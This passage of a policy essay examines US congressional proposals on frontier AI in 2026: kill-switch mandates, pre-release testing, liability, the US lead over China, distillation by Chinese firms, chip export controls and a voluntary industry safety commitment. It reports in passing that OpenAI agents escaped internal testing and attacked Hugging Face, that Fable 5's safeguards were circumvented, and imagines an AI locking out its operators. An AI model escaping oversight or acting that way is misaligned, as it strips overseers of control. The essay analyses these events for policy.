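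The second part would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to use that ability, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the secretary could act after a loss of control, or after a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Both figures are well below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for catastrophic risk. The response would be graduated, from a slowdown to a complete shutdown, and companies would have to report incidents and preserve records.

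Lieu's strongest argument concerned Anthropic, not OpenAI. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu was right that the government already had a kill switch of sorts, and that it was a bad one. In an opinion article, he complained that Washington had "to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and had no defined thresholds or intermediate steps.

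Some security specialists dislike the required switch. A critique in CyberScoop called it a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers would find and use, and compared it to the Clipper Chip. In the 1990s the US government promoted that chip for encrypting phone calls while keeping a way to decrypt them, and it abandoned the plan after researchers found flaws and the public objected. The comparison is only partly fair, because under this bill the company would operate the switch itself when the government ordered its use. Any firm that runs a model on its own servers can already cut off customers. But a system that can stop every copy of a model at once is a tempting target for attackers, and the rules would need to specify how companies must protect it.

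A kill switch may also fail when people need it most. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines an AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its operators. A legal order would not help them get back in. In less extreme cases, detecting the problem quickly matters more than having a switch. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time in July, but it did not know that they were attacking Hugging Face. A sudden shutdown could also do harm if hospitals or banks depend on the model, which is a good reason for the bill's intermediate steps.

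The bill may not cover internal tests either. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but says it would address future incidents involving a "deployed" model. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack was an unreleased prototype.

### Tillis between the camps

Thom Tillis agreed with Hawley that the danger was not a hoax and with Johnson that industry should move first. He proposed self-regulation that Congress could later write into law. By September 29 he had added to this plan, telling Roll Call that the companies should work out which "self-imposed regs" they could operate within and suggesting "some sort of a certification", possibly like the international standards for quality management.

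Under those standards, a company documents its procedures and pays an outside body to check that it follows them. The certificate covers only the procedures, so a factory can earn one while consistently making a mediocre product. A frontier developer could likewise earn one by fully following a weak safety plan. Certification would still have been useful in July, when OpenAI failed to act on warnings or use software it already had, because an outside auditor is quite likely to notice such failures.

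Tillis's approach was more likely to win White House support than Hawley's. The Joint Commitment that Trump and the executives signed that day said it might make sense "over time" to turn its steps into laws or regulations. But Tillis did not say when Congress should step in if the companies failed to agree.

### The populists and the voters

Outside Congress, the Republicans most hostile to the AI industry came from the populist right. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared on September 15 at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, which also featured the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In October 2025 Bannon had signed a public statement that went much further than any of the three bills, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

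Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, chairs Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against new data centers. In the interview that ChinaTechNews reposted, she asked for guardrails that protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". Her specific demands were mostly about data centers. She wanted states and towns to keep their say over them, residents to learn which company is behind a project before officials decide on it, and no use of eminent domain, the government's power to take private land with compensation. She also opposed making Americans subsidize the industry through electricity bills and tax breaks. Her group did not want a blanket moratorium on data centers.

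Kremer and Hawley therefore have the same opponents but propose different remedies. A town could win all of Kremer's demands without making any AI model safer. Hawley has tried to join the two causes. *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), an article on jobs, data centers and safety, begins with hundreds of residents packing a school gymnasium in Festus, Missouri, for a municipal meeting.

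Republican voters seem more willing than their leaders to require an off switch for AI. Ted Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger regulation. In that poll, 86% of voters, including a majority of Republicans, supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Kremer's cause is also popular. In a July Fox News poll, cited in the article that ChinaTechNews reposted, 70% of registered voters opposed building AI data centers in their area.

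Support for the bills is probably weaker than the polls suggest. Few people would oppose an off switch if nobody mentioned its drawbacks, and a voter may oppose a data center because of their electricity bill, not because they fear rogue AI agents. But the shutdown poll is evidence against the idea that Moran is out of step with Republican voters.

### The leaders' objections and the replies

Most Republicans at Hawley's hearing responded by raising competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but did not want to "fall behind China". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published a year earlier in the libertarian magazine Reason, made a similar argument on economic grounds, contending that Hawley's testing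 bill and the AI LEAD Act would set back both American AI and the economy.

Moran, who sits on the House select committee on China, saw no conflict between the bill's mandate and progress in AI. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said when he introduced the bill. One of its supporters, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust an AI agent with more important work if its maker can stop it. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, but it is less convincing as an argument for a mandate, since a company that could win customers this way would have a reason to build in the ability to stop its agents without a law.

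The worry about executive power applies more to Moran's bill than to Hawley's. When Cruz blocked Warner's safety-board bill, he said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Moran's bill would let the homeland security secretary halt a company's main product, which is more power than the board would have had through its technical standards. It would also let the agency define which companies and incidents count, which would worry Thune because he was resisting that kind of rulemaking authority.

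Lieu replied that the executive branch had already shut down two models without any such law. With thresholds and intermediate steps, a company would at least know when the government may act and what it may do first. This argument is persuasive if the new power replaces the improvised one. If a secretary could still use export controls to get around the thresholds, the law would add a power without limiting the old one.

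Hawley's bills address Cruz's objections more directly. The Energy Department could change which systems its testing program covers only if Congress passed a law approving the change, and under the liability plan judges and juries would decide each case. The remaining danger is that any state's attorney general could sue, and an ambitious one could target a company for political reasons.

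## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead over China

Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development because he thought China would overtake the United States, and Thune promised that a safety law would not harm the American lead. Neither spelled out the argument they both relied on, which is that a safety rule would delay American models, Chinese developers would close the gap in the meantime, and the United States would then lose more than it gained by avoiding an accident.

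Whether a safety rule would threaten the United States' lead depends on the rule. A two-year halt to AI development would very probably give China the lead, whereas a duty to report break-ins would take a little of developers' staff time. None of the leaders appears to have estimated how many days a particular bill would delay American developers, or how many days of delay the United States could absorb without losing its lead.

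### How large the lead is

Researchers usually measure the lead by how much earlier an American model reached a Chinese model's score on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method to compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. It takes scores from the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis compares models of different ages.

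On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4. The gap grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so it always looks smallest just after a strong Chinese release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23. Measured to that date, the gap was 52 days.

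Comparing scores on a single day can mislead even more. In October, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index. Three leading American models had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58. Six weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. American companies had released stronger models in between. Artificial Analysis also occasionally changes the tests behind this index, so Raschka did not use it to compare models over time.

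Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a longer lag on its own index. It estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For the best open-weight models since January 2026, it puts the average lag behind closed models at four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months, so the frontier was probably moving faster than usual in 2026. If so, a lead of three or four months now represents a bigger difference in ability than it did two years ago.

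Public test scores may make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train, intentionally or not, on test questions that are available online.

Old tests cause a different problem, because a follower can match the leaders on them after the leaders have moved to a newer kind of model. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models within separate eras and set each era's best result to 100. By that method, China's DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models three months earlier.

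Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in performance rather than time. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index had found the top American and Chinese models near parity, with a performance gap of 2.7%. That figure doesn't show how long China would need to catch up, since the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought Moonshot's previous model could narrow the gap within "weeks". By Raschka's count, that model was 95 days behind when its parameters came out, so Moonshot gained about a month with the next one.

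The United States seems to lead China by about three to four months in released models in late 2026. The lead can shrink to less than two months right after a strong Chinese release, and it may be longer on skills that public tests don't measure. Nobody outside the companies knows the gap between unreleased models.

### A 45-day review set against the lead

Suppose that a law made American developers wait 45 days, the period in Mark Warner's safety-board bill, for government testing before each release, and that Chinese developers carried on as before.

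| Comparison | Gap without the rule | Gap with a 45-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the day Moonshot began selling it | 52 days | 7 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the day its parameters came out (Raschka) | 64 days | 19 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3 (Raschka) | 93 days | 48 days |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, average (Epoch AI) | 4 months | About 2.5 months |
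| Chinese models from 2023 to about the end of 2025, average (Epoch AI) | 7 months | About 5.5 months |

Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1. The review would have delayed it to October 16, one week before Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale. The Republican leaders were therefore right that even a short delay can erase most of the lead if it comes at a bad time, though on average it would erase between a fifth and two fifths.

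The delay does not add up from one model to the next, though, as long as the developer can keep working during the review. The table shows the day customers would get each model from a company that finishes a new one every 90 days.

| Model | No rule | Review while work continues | All work stops during each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Second | Day 90 | Day 135 | Day 180 |
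| Third | Day 180 | Day 225 | Day 315 |
| Fourth | Day 270 | Day 315 | Day 450 |

If the company's engineers keep working on the next model while officials test the current one, every model arrives 45 days late. If all work stops during each test, the delays add up, and the fourth model arrives 180 days late, almost twice the gap that Raschka measured in December. Johnson's objection is therefore much stronger against a moratorium than against a test before release, and politicians who treat the two as the same make testing seem to cause far more delay than it would.

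The distinction gets weaker when companies use their newest models to build the next ones, as Amodei said they increasingly do. Suppose a new model makes a company's researchers 20% faster, and the law bars the company from using it even internally during the review. The company would lose about nine days of work on each model, and those losses would add up. This makes it harder to prevent another Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, and the rules most likely to catch such an escape could also slow research. Congress could reduce the lost time by letting a company use a new model internally under close monitoring.

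The objection that safety rules would lose the United States its lead over China hardly applies to the bills that Republican leaders and Obernolte had worked on, because neither the FRONTIER Act nor the reported draft by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz would make a company wait for approval. It applies more to Hawley's testing bill. If officials made companies wait for test results, a six-month backlog would delay them by more than the entire U.S. lead.

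### How distillation helps Chinese developers keep up

The calculation above assumes that Chinese companies would advance at the same speed whatever American companies did. That is probably wrong, because some of their progress comes from American models.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs chips and a capable model to start from, but it can skip much of the expensive trial and error. Many developers legitimately distill their own models, but American companies' terms of use forbid rivals from distilling the companies' models.

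In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around American companies' regional restrictions, the developers bought access through a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations". MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

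The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work and wrote that it significantly shortened development time, but did not quantify the saving in their summary. Some of their dates also look wrong. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek updated both of its models after their first release, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The main accusation is still credible, since the agencies described specific methods and said which American models each company had used, but "critical core" may be an exaggeration. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index in October, and a developer that only copied would find it hard to overtake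 the models it copied from.

Delaying a model's release also delays competitors' ability to distill it. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If a review had held Fable 5 back for 45 days, Moonshot would have received that data 45 days later. The American lead would have shrunk by the full 45 days if Moonshot had copied nothing, and not at all if its progress had depended entirely on copying. The actual reduction would have been somewhere between, so the table of gaps above probably overstates how much a review would shorten the lead.

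The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A company can do all of this while officials test its next model. Some safety rules would help directly. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to explain how they protect their models' parameters. A competitor that stole a model's parameters would not need to distill the model.

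### American companies that use Chinese models

The United States can have the best model and still lose customers to a cheaper one. This concerned the Republican chairmen Moolenaar and Garbarino, who published the results of their joint inquiry on November 20. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) summarizes the question behind the inquiry as whether American businesses had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

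Many American companies had already chosen Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the chairmen cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The same article reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, because anyone can download the models for free.

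The chairmen compared this to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese manufacturers whose cheap telecommunications equipment spread through small American networks despite a congressional warning in 2012. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. They also concluded in the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that much use of Chinese models is hard to track, that Beijing promotes it to make other countries dependent, and that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the risks.

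The comparison with Huawei is useful but imperfect. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees agreed that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A downloaded model also keeps working if its maker stops supporting it. But a model can contain faults or hidden behavior that its users never find, and businesses that build their products around Chinese models may come to rely on China for improvements.

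Congress had not passed an AI safety law, so American safety law cannot have caused this problem. Businesses chose Chinese models because they cost less and were easy to adapt, and the chairmen found that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. Amazon released a stronger American open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, but Raschka put it 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Kimi. The chairmen's first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", therefore addresses the cause more directly than a refusal to regulate would.

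Their findings support one version of the China objection. If a law added heavy costs to American open-weight models, more businesses would download Chinese ones, and the government would have tested neither kind. Congress could avoid this by exempting smaller models and paying for the tests. It could also apply the same tests to Chinese models that American companies use in important systems. Republicans who worry about what ordinary evaluations might miss in a Chinese model have good reason to want better evaluations in general.

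### Amodei's answer and China's own rules

In his September essay, Amodei tried to answer the objection that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. He wanted to slow down by no more than the length of that lead. Using the December figure for the lead, the total delay could be about 93 days. The companies could use that time for one long review or for a permanent 45-day wait before each release, but they could not stop work for three months for every model.

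This limit is sensible but has two weaknesses. Estimates of the lead run from less than two months to more than seven, so a cautious government and an optimistic company could disagree about how much time they had. And if American companies used up the whole lead, China would catch up, which no Republican leader would accept. A smaller allowance, perhaps half the lead, would be easier to defend.

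The agreements he hoped for with authoritarian governments would help more than one side slowing down alone, but inspectors would have to check what Chinese companies do inside their data centers, and there is no established way to do that. Meanwhile, he wanted to extend the US lead by withholding chips from China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that he compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, though that does not make the argument wrong.

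China regulates its AI developers, although politicians sometimes describe the race as one between regulated Americans and unregulated Chinese. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration (the country's internet regulator) issued with six other agencies. Their services must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

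These measures mostly concern censorship, although they also cover matters such as privacy and discrimination. They exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so they would do little about an agent that escapes during an internal test. American officials should not assume that China has the danger under control. But for more than three years, Chinese companies have had to satisfy officials before launching chatbots, and they have still come within a few months of the frontier. They might have come closer without the checks, but their experience is evidence that government review before a launch does not always mean losing the race.

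### Whether the loss would outweigh the danger

Even if a safety review shrinks the United States' lead over China, Republican leaders still have to show that this loss is worse than the accidents the review would prevent. Whether it is worse depends a lot on why the lead matters.

Some people expect that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, and that the first country to reach that point will gain a permanent lead. A head start of a few weeks could then decide the race, which is roughly what Trump implied when he said that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a serious argument for speed, but on this view the models would also be the most powerful ever built, and developers would be deploying them in a hurry. A government that expected this should especially want to know whether the models obey their operators.

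Another view is that countries benefit from AI gradually, as businesses, scientists and armed forces learn to use it. If so, it matters little whether the newest American model is 93 or 48 days ahead, and much more which country has more chips, electricity and customers. A six-week delay in releasing a model would cost American companies some sales, but most customers would keep using the previous American model instead of switching to a Chinese one. The armed forces could use the new model during the tests if the law allowed it.

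The strongest remaining objection is that American rules do nothing about Chinese models. Testing American agents would not prevent a Chinese agent from taking over a large part of the internet. This limits what a law can achieve, but testing American models would still cover a large share of the danger, because American companies had the most capable models in December and the summer's break-ins all involved American models.

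On balance, the risk of losing the lead to China is a good argument against a long halt to development and against testing with no deadline, but a weak one against a short review that lets other work continue. It has almost no bearing on rules about reporting incidents, securing test environments or letting in outside auditors.

### Chip sales and the Republican split

If every week of the lead is precious, the government should also avoid helping China to catch up. Republicans were divided on this.

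Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run frontier models. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the best ones, and Chinese factories cannot make enough comparable chips to meet demand. Khawam reported that Alibaba's top AI scientist saw at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of this shortage. Restricting China's access to chips slows Chinese developers without slowing American ones, so it avoids the trade-off between speed and safety that made Republican leaders wary of regulation.

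The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both restricted China's access to advanced chips. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which were far more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there. In January, a Commerce Department rule capped shipments of each chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States, and the United States would collect a 25% tariff. According to Khawam, the cap would still let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-level chips, about twice what its own factories were likely to produce in 2026. Sales up to the cap would therefore roughly triple China's supply for the year.

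David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the policy by arguing that the United States keeps more influence if Chinese AI runs on American chips. He said a strict ban would guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, helping them improve their products, and would deprive American companies of money for research. The argument is reasonable, and export controls have probably encouraged China to build up its own industry, but China was already doing that. A vice chairman of its semiconductor association told state media, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better."

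Legal sales seem to have been small so far. Beijing told its companies to pause orders and reportedly made them buy Chinese chips alongside American ones. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that H200 sales in China were less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. These low sales weaken the charge that Trump had already given away the lead. They also weaken Sacks's case, because a country that buys few American chips does not become dependent on them.

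Republicans in Congress had objected well before the autumn. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, and on January 21 his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. According to Khawam, that version had four main parts:

- The Commerce Department would have to deny every license to send chips more powerful than the H200 to China and other countries of concern.
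- For chips like the H200, the department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale.
- Existing licenses for these chips would end, and the department could issue no new ones until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead.
- Trusted American cloud companies could send chips to their own data centers in friendly countries with fewer licenses.

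The bill's power to block sales would be limited in practice. Mast copied it from the law on arms exports. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law since the 1970s without stopping a single sale, mainly because the president can veto them. The bill's outright ban on selling the best chips would matter more. Sacks wrote "Correct" when he shared a post that described the bill as an attack on presidential authority.

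In July, Senator Jim Banks got a bill with the same name into the Senate's version of the annual defense policy bill. In his summary, published in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he presents it as support for Trump's policy. It would extend the existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to certify that sales of less advanced chips met certain conditions. He doesn't mention any power for Congress to block a sale. This looks like a compromise with the White House, perhaps a wise one, since Congress had dropped Banks's previous chip bill from the defense bill a year earlier after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

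Senate Republicans agreed to add two more chip measures to the defense bill, Roll Call reported. Tom Cotton of Arkansas wanted exporters to track where advanced chips end up, and a House committee had approved a similar bill 42 to 0. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted allied countries to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. But the defense bill was stuck until after the election. Much of the AI industry was also inconsistent about China. A trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied against Cotton's measure, arguing that foreign customers would stop trusting American products.

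Republican anger became much more public after the party lost the midterms. On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes what followed. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Katie Britt of Alabama called Huang's support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable", although the administration had approved such sales. Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the law and now had technology to help locate its chips. A Justice Department official told Newsweek there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

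The White House replied that it had always wanted the most advanced chips to go to American innovators and not to "Chinese shell companies". The January rule did not cover Nvidia's best chips, so the reply is accurate on that point, but it does not address Britt's complaint about the older ones.

Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, was more critical of his own party. In a television discussion that ChinaTechNews (2026) summarized, he said it had largely been a "rubber stamp" for the administration and had suffered for it at the election. He wanted to know who had approved the sales. Michael McCaul of Texas, who had warned against the export licenses a year earlier, expected the affair to build momentum for tighter controls.

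Mast, Ricketts and McCaul were consistent on chips, because they tried to protect the lead even when it meant opposing a Republican president or a very rich American company. Trump's decisions are harder to reconcile, because he rejected new safety rules on the grounds that the United States had to stay ahead, yet approved sales that could have tripled China's supply of the chips it most needed. Sacks's theory could be used to defend both decisions, but only if losing a few weeks of the lead matters less than American influence over Chinese developers. In that case, a delay of a few weeks for safety testing should also be acceptable.

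## Whether voluntary commitments are enough and who could stop a dangerous model

By the end of September, Johnson and Trump could offer the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in place of a law. Trump signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang, and posted it on Truth Social after the White House lunch. "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," Trump said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He also called it "morally binding", but the companies have no other obligation to follow it.

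A voluntary agreement could replace a law if companies kept their promises without being forced to. Even then, someone would need the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that it believes is safe.

### What the companies promised

The page starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that follow:

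1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
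4. A committee of independent board members oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The first clause is broader than some bills in Congress. It applies during training, so it should cover internal tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Moran's shutdown bill, by contrast, may cover only deployed models.

The third clause is weaker than it looks because the auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. If a company plans to review one in every 100 test runs for signs that an agent escaped, and does so, the auditor can report that the control works, even though an escape in any of the other 99 runs would go unnoticed. The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act are meant to close this gap, at least for the largest developers.

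AI companies also choose their own auditors. Public companies do too, but after the Enron scandal Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit them. Nobody inspects AI auditors. An industry body could do part of that job. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported two weeks before the lunch that the three companies were exploring one modeled on the regulator for American brokers. If it wrote common standards, auditors could at least check a company against those and not just against its own intentions.

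No official or court can penalize a company for breaking the commitment itself. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Roll Call reported that when reporters asked Trump why the executives could be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The agreement relies on outside evaluators, but Trump also said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

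The Federal Trade Commission could still treat a broken promise as consumer deception, and investors could sue a company that misled them while selling shares. But both remedies apply to false statements, so a company that honestly describes weak controls is unlikely to face either.

The signatories wrote that "over time" it might make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) described it as in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. There is a good argument for trying safety checks before making them compulsory, because companies and auditors can learn which ones work while the checks are still easy to change. But a trial needs an end date and a way to tell whether it has succeeded, and the phrase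 "over time" doesn't specify either.

For more than two months the four promises had no dates at all. The White House task force on advanced AI adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On December 3 its leaders met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

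- By December 31, each company forms the internal team, hires the outside auditor and announces a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The dates are an improvement and much earlier than anything the FRONTIER Act would have required. But an auditor could start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit, and Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Although Jeff Bezos ate lunch with Trump, Amazon is not one of the six signatories, so the agreement also does not cover its open-weight model Ergo.

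### The government's opt-in review

The administration had a second voluntary arrangement, from an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed on June 2. It lets companies show the government a new model before releasing it. On August 4 the White House discussed the terms with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. It had no plans to publish them, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

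According to the business site Enterprise DNA (2026), a developer can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted commercial partners. Officials use that time to find out whether someone could use the model to discover flaws in software. The terms are secret, so the number of days is hard to confirm. If this account is right, the review focuses more on what hackers might do with a model than on what the model might do on its own. It would also begin too late to prevent a model from escaping during the company's earlier internal tests.

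The government has a reason to hide its test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them. It has much less reason to hide who is eligible for a review, how long reviews take and what officials do with the results. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described complaints from companies outside the largest few. On September 9, ARI (2026) and other advocates asked Trump to release the framework. Republicans who suspect big AI companies of wanting rules that shut out competitors should find this arrangement at least as suspicious as a public law, because the biggest companies helped review rules that their smaller rivals could not read.

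The testers' independence is also in doubt. The Commerce Department's AI safety center is supposed to be an independent division, but the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That makes it harder for outsiders to tell a technical finding from a political one.

### What the president could do about a bad result

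If the government's testers found a serious danger, the company could legally ignore them. No federal law gives the president a general power to stop an American company from releasing an AI model because it is unsafe. He would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes:

- *Export controls* let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to a technology. Unlike Anthropic in June, a company that could check its users' nationality would be free to keep serving Americans.
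- *The Defense Production Act* lets the president put government orders first and demand information from industry. President Biden used it to make developers report on their largest models. It does not clearly let a president forbid a sale.
- *Government contracts* give officials leverage over companies that want federal business. A company can give up the business.

A president could also order a company to hold a model back, but courts might not uphold the order. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A developer challenging such an order could cite that case.

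In practice, most companies would probably comply with a call from Trump, at least for a while, because they need his goodwill on chips, data centers and contracts. But this kind of power works best on companies that want something from the president, and he could use it just as easily against a company whose model is safe.

### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Mark Warner's bill would replace both voluntary arrangements with legal requirements. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

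Warner described the bill on the Senate floor on September 29 as "pared down as possible", and it was narrower than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. The board would see a model before its public release, but Roll Call reported no power to block one because of a bad result. Presumably the board could act against a company that violated its standards, so much would depend on what those standards required.

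Brian Schatz asked whether anyone trusted companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves instead of maximizing their value. The companies do have an incentive to maximize their value, but they also have some reason for caution. OpenAI had postponed its share offering, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reported, so Anthropic had a financial reason to avoid another incident. Still, companies make money when they release a model, and the legal claims may never come.

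Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". Like Thune's worry about rulemaking, this is a reasonable concern about political favoritism. Federal judges serve for life, and they have to hear both sides and explain their decisions. The White House's informal hold over the safety center makes Cruz's worry more convincing.

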